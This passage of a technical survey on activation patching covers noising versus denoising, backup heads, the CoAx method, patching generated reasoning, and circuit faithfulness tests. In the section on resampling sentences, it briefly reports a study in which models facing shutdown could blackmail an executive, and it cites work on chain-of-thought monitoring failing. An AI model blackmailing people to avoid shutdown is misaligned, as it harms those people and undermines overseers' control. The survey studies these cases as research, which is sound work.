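| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object task, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlations fell further in larger models, to 0.15 for the indirect object task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the task about years in GPT-2 XL. The two rankings agree best when the prompts are most alike. This is what we would expect from the bound, because similar prompts make both differences small.

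Using similar prompts does not solve the problem, because it also changes what the experiment can detect. When the names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, and noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26. When unrelated names are used instead, which removes the repetition, noising ranks one of these heads second.

Interaction is also rare in some of the models used to test circuit-finding methods. The Tracr compiler turns a program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The compiled model stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch and its bypass can interact only if one operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any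 component or input pair. A method can therefore do well on these models without handling the interactions found in trained models.

### Interaction in the indirect object circuit

The detailed results for the indirect object task come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the corrupted prompts use unrelated names. The table gives changes in logit difference for some of the circuit's heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

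| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

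L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but its interaction cancels almost nine tenths of that effect, and the head ranks only 12th under noising. L9H6 ranks second under denoising but 142nd under noising, because noising this name mover improves the model's performance. Someone who ranked heads by noising alone could discard a main component of the circuit as harmful.

Denoising instead misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 there, at 19th. The choice of contrast probably explains much of this difference. To copy "Mary", the name movers need both the information about which position to avoid and the names themselves (an AND arrangement). The corrupted prompts do not normally contain "John" or "Mary", so restoring the position information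 alone is not enough.

The effects behind these averages also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect, so the average alone makes these heads' roles look much more consistent than they are.

### From single heads to pairs and groups

The effects of single heads do not add up to the effect of a group. For two components, the cross-interaction is

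cross-interaction = effect of noising both − effect of noising A − effect of noising B

The cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the OR model and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND model. The interaction with the rest of the model has the opposite sign in each case. A redundant component matters less while everything else is clean, so its interaction with the rest of the model is negative, but it matters more once its duplicate is noised, so the cross-interaction is positive.

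The task about years shows partial redundancy. Noising the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and noising the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Noising both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Heads in series show the opposite effect. In the indirect object task, noising S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and noising induction head L5H5 lowers it by 1.082. Noising both lowers it by only about 1.79, a cross-interaction of −0.503, because L8H6 has less information to pass on once L5H5 is noised. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head of this kind had negative cross-interactions.

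Noising the circuit's 26 heads at every position lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also noised, so these heads favor the correct name in the first case and the wrong name in the second. Noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result.

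Measuring every interaction is impractical because a set of 26 heads contains about 67 million groups of two or more, only 325 of which are pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising the whole set equals the sum of the single effects plus the cross-interactions of all these groups. Researchers who measure only single heads and pairs implicitly assume that the remaining interactions are small or cancel.

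### Redundant causes and inactive backups

Philosophers distinguish two ways an event can have more than one sufficient cause. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle's breaking is overdetermined, as in the OR model. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Preemption is harder to detect by patching. Suppose B writes only what A has failed to write:

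A = U, B = max(U − A, 0), Y = A + B

| Run | U | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A and B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B matters only after A has failed. It is 0 in both unpatched runs, so patching it alone replaces 0 with 0. Noising and denoising therefore both miss B, whereas denoising would have found either copy in the OR model. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses the backup, but in this model noising also misses A, because B fully compensates for its loss. Ablation can find A only if B compensates imperfectly.

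Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. For B, a suitable activation would come from the run in which A is noised, where B is 1. Inserting that value into the corrupted run raises Y to 1, which shows that B can produce the answer.

It is less clear how often this matters in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that similar components usually make additive contributions, which single patches can detect. The two MLPs in the task about years fall between these cases, since patching each alone has a detectable effect but the separate effects understate the joint one. Mueller still argues against accepting that single patches miss some components, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and methods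 that miss redundant components would then consistently miss those kinds of information.

There is better evidence for preemption. After Wang and colleagues reported backup name movers in 2022, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would appear to add only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so backups can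 also arise without it.

Some recovery after an ablation involves no backup. If removing a head shrinks the size of the residual stream from 5 to 4, layer normalisation makes every remaining contribution a quarter larger, even though no other head has changed its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies this rescaling as one source of self-repair.

### Conditional co-ablation

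If a backup becomes active only when something else fails, researchers can search for it by causing the failure first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers, and CoAx scores every other head.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and measure how much the logits change.
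3. Remove the primary set and record the new logits as a second reference.
4. Remove the primary set together with each candidate, and measure the change from the second reference.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the preemption example, removing B changes nothing while A is present but changes Y from 1 to 0 once A is gone, so B gets a high score. An irrelevant head scores zero, as does a head that matters equally in both situations, because the subtraction is meant to cancel equal effects. Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's original probability. This measure can be computed without knowing the correct answer, but it cannot distinguish a head that becomes more helpful from one that becomes more harmful.

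The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set, including those that involve several members at once. CoAx obtains this sum without measuring each interaction separately. It evaluates the prompts 2n + 2 times for n candidates, or 284 times for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts on one GPU, this took 5.7 seconds, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

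Removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks these eight above the other 133 candidate heads. Under CoAx, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave 75.8 per cent.

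Two controls support the view that the method finds backups for these particular heads. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage, and the score for finding the backups fell to about 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance. They also held the layer normalisation factors at their original values, which raised the score from 94.1 to 98.3 per cent, so rescaling adds noise to the ranking but does not produce the ranking itself.

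They then removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random figure varied widely. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups also narrowed the gap between the circuit's response to removing the name movers and the full model's, from 0.47 to 0.24. Ranking heads only by their effect after this removal narrowed the gap further, to 0.18, but removing the heads chosen this way disrupted the model in ways that removing the known backups did not.

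The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

CoAx also requires the researcher to know the primary set. It removes heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can add false information as well as delete true information. It scores each head at all positions together. Scoring each head separately at the 15 positions of the shops sentence, with the three name movers at END as the primary set, would take 4,316 evaluations instead of 284. Finding the heads first and then testing the positions of the highest-ranked ones would take fewer evaluations.

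### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting interaction as a finding, as epidemiologists do when a treatment's effect depends on the patient's age. They argue against removing it from the results by reporting only denoising effects, because the denoising ranking omits heads necessary to the circuit. Controlling for every interaction would require testing an impractical number of combinations. A large interaction indicates that a head's score depends on the rest of the model, and that a search that adds one head at a time may miss part of the mechanism.

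They also found that heads with the same role in the indirect object circuit often had similar interactions. Most name movers and backups had negative interactions, while the heads that detect the repeated name had positive interactions and almost no denoising effect. However, the sign does not identify the role, since both negative name movers also had positive interactions. Four backups that behave like name movers had negative interactions, which suggests redundancy, but noising the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02. Another backup, L10H2, had a small interaction of −0.07, yet noising the name movers raised its effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

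A positive cross-interaction can mean that one head backs up another, or that a harmful head has become less harmful. The second explanation applies to the negative name movers, which have positive cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads. Without S-inhibition head L8H6, the damage done by negative name mover L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. Researchers should therefore report each head's effect before and after the other is noised, as well as the difference.

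Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by removing groups of them, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check their interpretation against an independent account. In a new circuit, a large interaction is a reason to test particular pairs and groups of heads, but it doesn't show what those heads do.

### Both directions, then pairs, then groups

A study can apply these tests in order of cost:

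1. Noise and denoise every component or position with the same prompt pairs. Report both effects in logits, along with their difference, which requires no further runs. Use at least one close contrast and one that removes the information under study entirely.
2. Check the components that score near zero in both directions but whose activations differ between the prompts. Patch each one while recording the later components it might affect, then patch it while holding those components fixed. This can reveal routes that cancel.
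3. Noise and denoise pairs. Start with components that have large interactions, and with positions that could hold copies of the same information. In a grid of 12 layers and 15 positions, pairing positions only within a layer leaves 1,260 pairs, compared with 16,110 pairs of cells overall.
4. Noise the components found so far as a group, and measure every remaining component again. Add those whose effects grow, and repeat. Compare the growth with what happens after noising other groups that do similar damage.
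5. Freeze the suspected backups at their original values while the group is noised. If the output falls further, they were helping to maintain it.
6. For each link left out of the graph, state which patches failed to detect it, in which directions, and with which other components noised.

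## Patching text that the model is generating

The patches described so far acted on a prompt whose text stayed fixed. When a model writes a long answer, each token it produces becomes input for the next, so a patch can change later words as well as later activations. The patch can therefore affect the final answer through an internal route, the cached keys and values that attention heads use at later positions, and through a text route, the words the model writes after the patch.

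Models also usually sample each token at random from their output probabilities. Sampling adds the random term that a transformer reading a fixed prompt lacks, so the process is a time series in the full sense. A difference between one patched run and one unpatched run no longer establishes an effect, because two unpatched runs might also differ. The researcher has to compare many patched runs with many unpatched ones.

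Random sampling also helps establish causation. Suppose two runs share every token up to some point and then sample different words. Their activations up to that point are identical, so only chance determined which run got which word, as in a randomised trial. Over many such runs, no hidden common cause of the word and the answer can explain a difference in the answers.

### Fixed text and free generation

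In a fixed-text experiment, the researcher patches one step and then feeds the model the tokens from the unpatched run, regardless of what it would have written. Any later effect must come through the model's internal activations, because the text is the same in both runs. In a free-generation experiment, the model writes its own continuation after the patch, so the effect can come through both the activations and the text. To test the effect of the text alone, the researcher gives the unpatched model the tokens that the patched model wrote.

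For example, suppose a model writes one word, "so" or "but", and then answers yes or no. A patch just before that word changes an activation that the model reads again when it answers. The probability of "yes" depends on both the activation and the word:

| Activation | After "so" | After "but" |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Patched | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the model always writes "so" without the patch and "but" with it, the patch has an effect of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 under free generation. With the text fixed at "so", the patch has an effect of 0.1 through the internal route. Changing only the word, without the patch, has an effect of 0.2. The remaining 0.4 is an interaction, because "but" matters more when the patched activation is present. With the text fixed at "but", the effect through the internal route is 0.5, so researchers should report which text they fixed.

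The same problem arises when the model samples its tokens, though the numbers differ. If the patch raises the probability of "but" from 0.2 to 0.7 and the probability of "yes" from 0.24 to 0.72, the total effect on "yes" is 0.48. The internal route alone accounts for 0.18 of this, the text route alone for 0.10, and their interaction for the remaining 0.20.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The study added a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question and examined chains of thought that did not mention it. Adding the hint while keeping the reasoning written without it measured the direct effect. Removing the hint while keeping the reasoning written with it measured the effect through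 the reasoning. With the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was clear in all three smaller models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two.

The model wrote its most probable text each time, so each question and condition had only one text, and the confidence intervals do not cover other texts it might have sampled. The language model that checked the reasoning for mentions of the hint found only 31 per cent of them, so some of the reasoning judged not to mention the hint may have mentioned it.

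When a hint is added to the prompt, the model recomputes its activations at every word of the reasoning, even if the words stay the same, and these activations can carry the hint to the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore held both the words and their cached states fixed. They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid disease, then added a fact about the patient that had been missing while the model reasoned. The direct effect on the answer was about 7 per cent of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for an entry called "query on thyroxine". Most of the influence depended on the reasoning, but this experiment does not show how much came from the words and how much from their activations.

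### Effects that the words do not show

The internal route is easiest to see when both runs write the same thing. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. When they edited one MLP neuron just before the answer, the model wrote 15 instead of 17. Both runs wrote 1 first, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so the cache must have carried the effect to the second digit. Huang and Liu chose this example after seeing the results. Of twelve new wordings, only one qualified for a repeat of their follow-up test, and the answer stayed at 17 in that repeat.

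They also divided the change in the answer's distribution between the two digits, which, unlike a division between routes, always adds up:

total divergence = divergence of first digits + average divergence of second digits, given the first

The edit's effect on each of 18 related prompts was predicted from its effect on the other 17. Predictions that shifted only the first digit reduced the error by 38.5 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for predictions that could also shift the second. Measuring only the next token would therefore miss much of the edit's effect.

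In arithmetic, a model can encode a digit before writing it. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found directions in Gemma 4 12B that encode a two-digit result but barely affect the digit the model is about to write. They swapped these directions between sums whose results share a first digit. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6 per cent of cases the second digit became the donor's. They made the swap at layer 43 of 48, so only heads in the last few layers could carry its effect to the second digit.

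*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) fixes the text more strictly by having models process meaningless filler before they answer. In 500 pairs of addition problems, it transplanted the cache at 100 dots from one problem to the other. The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions. Most of the answers that changed became wrong but did not match the donor's, so the cache at the dots carries information about the result but does not fully determine it.

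A transplanted cache usually comes from a run on different text, which again makes the two routes hard to tell apart. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) moves caches between runs in which a model plays different characters. The change in the model's internal representations persists in a control with identical tokens, but the paper still describes the influences of the two routes as partly entangled.

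### Patching a chain of thought

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, compared two runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each of 32 word problems. The model reasoned before writing "The answer is" in the first run and wrote this phrase immediately in the second. For every token of the reasoning, they copied each attention head's output, one head at a time, into the second run at the position where the answer begins. They then pooled the results by part of speech to reduce noise.

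No single head had a meaningful effect. When Dura and colleagues combined the three best heads for each part of speech, the output moved towards that of the reasoning run. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. The heads therefore seem to carry both something common to reasoning on different problems and something specific to each problem.

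Pooling by part of speech hides when this information appears, because it groups numbers copied from the question, which come before the calculation, with the number that states the result, which comes after it. Heads at the later number may only be copying an answer that the model has already written. The measurements also cover only the answer's first token. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) instead tests the complete answer by copying the whole state of one reasoning token into a direct-answer run and letting the model finish.

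Dura and colleagues also disabled their selected heads while the model reasoned. Correct answers fell from 21 of 32 to none, while disabling random heads left 12 correct. But disabling heads selected for their response to random activations left only four correct. The results for these two selected sets differ on just four problems, too few to distinguish their effects (exact paired test, p = 0.125).

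### Correct and hallucinated continuations

Sampling can also produce both runs from a single prompt. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated (false). When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon". Akarlar patched the residual stream between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, one step after they could first differ, and let generation continue.

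Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. At the best layer for each direction, a patch from a hallucinated run made 21 of 24 correct runs hallucinate, while a patch from a correct run corrected only 8 of 24 hallucinated ones. Resampling alone gave a correct answer 10.4 per cent of the time, and patches from correct runs on other prompts did so 12.5 per cent of the time. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to trigger but hard to correct.

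With so few trials, the results for the best layers are weak evidence. Correction averaged 16 per cent over the 28 layers. If that were the true rate at every layer and the trials were independent, the best layer would reach 8 of 24 more than half the time. Akarlar measured the same patch, at layer 20 and step 1, in three separate experiments, and it corrected 5, 7 and 3 runs out of 24. The claim that correction needs patches at several steps is based on a rise from 3 corrected runs with one step to 8 with four, but the same single-step patch had corrected 7 in another experiment. In the other direction, the patch's effect fell from 21 runs to 14.

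The asymmetry is large at every layer, but the controls cover only correction. We don't know how often a correct run would go wrong if the model resampled everything after the first step without a patch, or with a patch from an unrelated prompt. Since resampling from the start rarely gave a correct answer, that rate could be high. The patch also leaves the first sampled token in place, so the text may still bias the run towards its original answer.

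### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models reason in vectors that are never turned into words. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model that produces six such vectors before it answers. Its task was to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16.

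Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and then restored one position at a time. Restoring the marker before the first vector recovered up to 100 per cent of the answers. Restoring the first vector recovered around 80 per cent, and restoring the second recovered around 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring the later vectors recovered none. But the intermediate result could be read from all six vectors, and the model kept most of its accuracy when the answer could attend to only one of the first four.

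So the third and fourth vectors contain usable information even though patching them has no effect. One explanation is that a late patch leaves the earlier vectors corrupted, and these can still affect the answer, whereas an early patch also corrects the vectors that follow. Patching an early vector while holding the later ones fixed would test this. The result may also be specific to short tasks. With four or more calculation steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, and with a prime number in place of 50, the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared.

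Anyone patching such a model also has to specify what the patch replaces, because the choice can change the result. In one comparison in *SCIT* (2026), patching only the current hidden state produced the target answer in 24.6 per cent of cases, patching only the cached vectors did so in 70.4 per cent, and patching both did so in all cases. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws a graph by intervening at one step and reading the model's state at a later one. If the steps in between respond to the intervention, an arrow from the first step to the fifth includes effects that pass through the second, third and fourth.

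### Resampling whole sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, intervened on sentences in 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest again 100 times, then compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. Both kinds of run share everything before that sentence, so the comparison is close to a randomised trial. However, it cannot separate effects through the model's internal activations from effects through the text, because a new sentence changes both.

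Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was likely to answer 20 until sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal. That sentence made the right answer, 19, much more likely. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 would not have revealed this effect, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

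Bogdan and colleagues drew two graphs of how sentences affect one another. They made the first by resampling, and an arrow in it means that one sentence makes another more or less likely to appear later. They made the second by keeping the text fixed, blocking all attention to one sentence, and measuring the change in the model's predictions of later tokens. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

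They describe the second graph as showing direct effects, but blocking attention from all later tokens also changes the activations in the intervening sentences, so an effect can still pass through them. Blocking attention only from the destination sentence, while holding the intervening cached states fixed, would remove these indirect routes.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, addressed the problem that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later. This resembles self-repair after an ablation, but it happens in the text. They studied four models in a scenario where an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive, with 20 chains of thought per model and 100 continuations per sentence. Under ordinary resampling, every kind of sentence had similar importance. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, plans mattered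 most and statements about self-preservation hardly at all. This selection weakens the randomisation, because continuations in which a plan never returns may differ from the rest in other ways after the deletion.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had effects close to zero, while sentences the model had sampled at that point had much larger effects. Edits the model would be unlikely to write can therefore understate the effect of the text, much as unnatural activations can distort a patch.

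One study tested whether a hint affects a model's answer through the reasoning the model writes. It took reasoning written with the hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to the same question without the hint. Across 40 problems, the hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as more sentences were added. But the study had selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint might have a similar effect. Comparing the two would show how much the hint contributed.

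An arrow or effect means something different in each of these experiments:

| Experiment | Later text | Cached activations | Routes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence resampling | Written anew | Change | All |
| Blocked attention | Fixed | Change | Internal, including through sentences between |
| Reasoning moved to a prompt without the hint | Fixed up to the cut, then written anew | Recomputed without the hint | From the hint through the text |
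| Reasoning and cache both held | Fixed | Fixed | Direct to the answer |

### Matching steps when lengths differ

When two continuations differ in length, step 40 of one may correspond to step 25 of the other. Researchers can match positions exactly up to the first different token. Activations at those positions can already differ from the patch onwards, so only a difference before the patch points to an error in the code. After the first different token, researchers need a landmark, such as the phrase "The answer is", which Dura and colleagues used. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) counts backwards from the point where the model starts to write its response, matching five reasoning vectors with the last five positions of a written chain of thought.

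Matching by distance assumes that both runs do the same things in the same order. Bogdan and colleagues matched sentences by meaning instead. For each sentence in the original text, they found the most similar sentence in the new text and counted the original as present if the similarity was above 0.8. This allows for changes in order and length, but two sentences that differ only in a number can also score as very similar. Researchers should check a sample of matches by hand and repeat the analysis with another threshold. They should also count a missing step as an outcome, because dropping the runs that lack it would select runs by what happened after the patch. If no landmark is reliable, researchers can still compare the final answers.

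### How many samples a claim needs

The required number depends mainly on the size of the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about this many independent runs per condition:

| Rates to distinguish | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 33% | 46 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |

Correcting for tests at 28 layers raises the first figure to about 93. Akarlar recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers chosen in advance. Trials on the same prompt add less information than trials on different prompts. If the three trials for each of Akarlar's prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the 24 trials would be equivalent to only 12 independent ones.

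With 100 continuations per condition, a study can reliably detect a change of about 20 percentage points at a single sentence, and with 1,000 it can detect about 6. Bürger and colleagues kept only effects above 8 points and used separate batches of 1,000 samples to select effects and estimate their size, which avoids overstating them. Random variation makes measures such as KL divergence positive even when nothing has changed, so they also need a comparison between two batches from the same condition to show how much divergence to expect by chance. With two possible answers and 100 runs per condition, the average KL divergence from chance alone is about 0.01.

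Sampling more continuations of one prompt makes the result more precise for that prompt only. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per sentence, which can show that sentence 13 mattered in one solution, but their evidence that plans generally matter more than calculations comes from ten problems.

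## Testing the finished circuit graph

Patching single components and paths identifies the parts of a circuit graph. It does not show whether these parts together account for the behaviour, because the effects of single components do not sum to their combined effect. Researchers therefore test the graph as a whole by ablating everything outside it and running the remaining circuit on the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

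Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) the average when everything outside circuit C is ablated. C∖K is the circuit with a further set of components K ablated, and M∖K is the full model with only K ablated. Wang and colleagues used three criteria for their circuit in the indirect object task:

- circuit faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small
- completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K within C
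- minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other members for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports a faithfulness gap of 0.46 for its circuit, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model. A circuit can match the intact model and still omit backup heads, so the paper also tests for completeness and minimality.

The earlier system of two copies, A and B, either of which is enough for the answer, shows how the criteria differ:

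| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Satisfies minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The circuit with only A matches the model exactly, but it is incomplete because ablating A leaves it at 0 and the full model at 1. The circuit with both copies satisfies minimality because A matters once B is gone, even though the circuit with only A is smaller and just as faithful.

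A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test completeness on all of them. Researchers ablate random sets instead, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes, but these may miss the set with the largest gap. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses a test that takes less compute, which ablates the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model can still do the task. This test can also miss omissions. In the earlier example of three copies of a fact, any two are enough. A circuit with two of them is faithful, and ablating both destroys the behaviour, so the circuit passes the test. But if we ablate only one of the two, the circuit can no longer do the task, while the full model still can because it has the third copy.

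Many studies report faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The choice of baseline affects the score. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the full model preferred the right answer by a margin of 0.55 on one kind of label. A circuit of 79 heads had a margin of 0.27, and keeping no heads gave −0.14. The circuit therefore kept 49 per cent of the full margin, but its score on the ratio above is 59 per cent.

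A larger circuit in the same study, with 189 heads, did better than the full model. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the researcher wants a circuit that performs well or one that behaves like the model.

Mueller and colleagues measure these goals separately. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve (higher is better), and the other is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size would get 1.3 and 0.3, while one whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 would get 0.9 and 0.1. The first method would therefore do better on the first score but worse on the second.

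On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance score of 0.75 (lower is better), compared with 0.03 for ordinary gradient estimates and 0.02 for exact patching of each connection. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49, while a gradient method that averages over several steps scored 0.01. Exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, so its results can be misleading when connections interact. The benchmark ranks methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they find but does not test those circuits for completeness.

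### How the ablation changes the result

The choice of ablation determines what the components outside the circuit contribute during the test. If their activations are replaced with those from a token-swapped prompt, they still carry everything the two prompts share, so high faithfulness means only that the difference between the prompts passes through the circuit. Zero ablation removes that shared information too, so the circuit has to perform the whole task alone.

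Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same circuits with different ablations in their token-copying task. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy when the other connections carried activations from corrupted prompts. Zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the models with 410 million parameters or more. When the other connections carried activations averaged over corrupted prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across the models.

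A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections the graph leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this looser test with one that keeps only the selected connections. For the set of connections that all their conditions shared, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. A high score on the looser test supports the choice of components but is little evidence for the selected connections between them.

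### Testing what the components compute

A faithful circuit shows which components matter, but labels describing what those components do are further claims. For example, if certain heads carry the order of the names, then replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts should have predictable effects. Researchers can test these predictions in two ways.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether what a hypothesis leaves out is in fact irrelevant. The researcher states which features of the prompt each component's output depends on, then replaces that output with the same component's output on a random prompt that shares those features. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

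An interchange intervention tests a feature that is relevant under the hypothesis. The researcher replaces an activation with one from a prompt where that feature has a different value, then checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Scrubbing and the interchange test can give different results. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to the S-inhibition heads that gives the position signal a weight of 2.31 and the name signal a weight of 0.99. Suppose we claim that these heads carry only the position signal. Scrubbing would use donors with the same order but unrelated names, and the formula predicts a fall from 3.30 to 2.31, so the claim is incomplete. In the interchange test, reversing the order alone made the model favour the other name on average, as the claim predicts. The claim would therefore pass if we recorded only that average preference.

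If a hypothesis passes causal scrubbing, the features it ignores can vary on these prompts without harming the behaviour, though a pass can also result from opposing errors cancelling. Simpler hypotheses get no advantage in this test. A hypothesis under which every detail of the prompt matters always passes, because the only permitted donor is the prompt itself.

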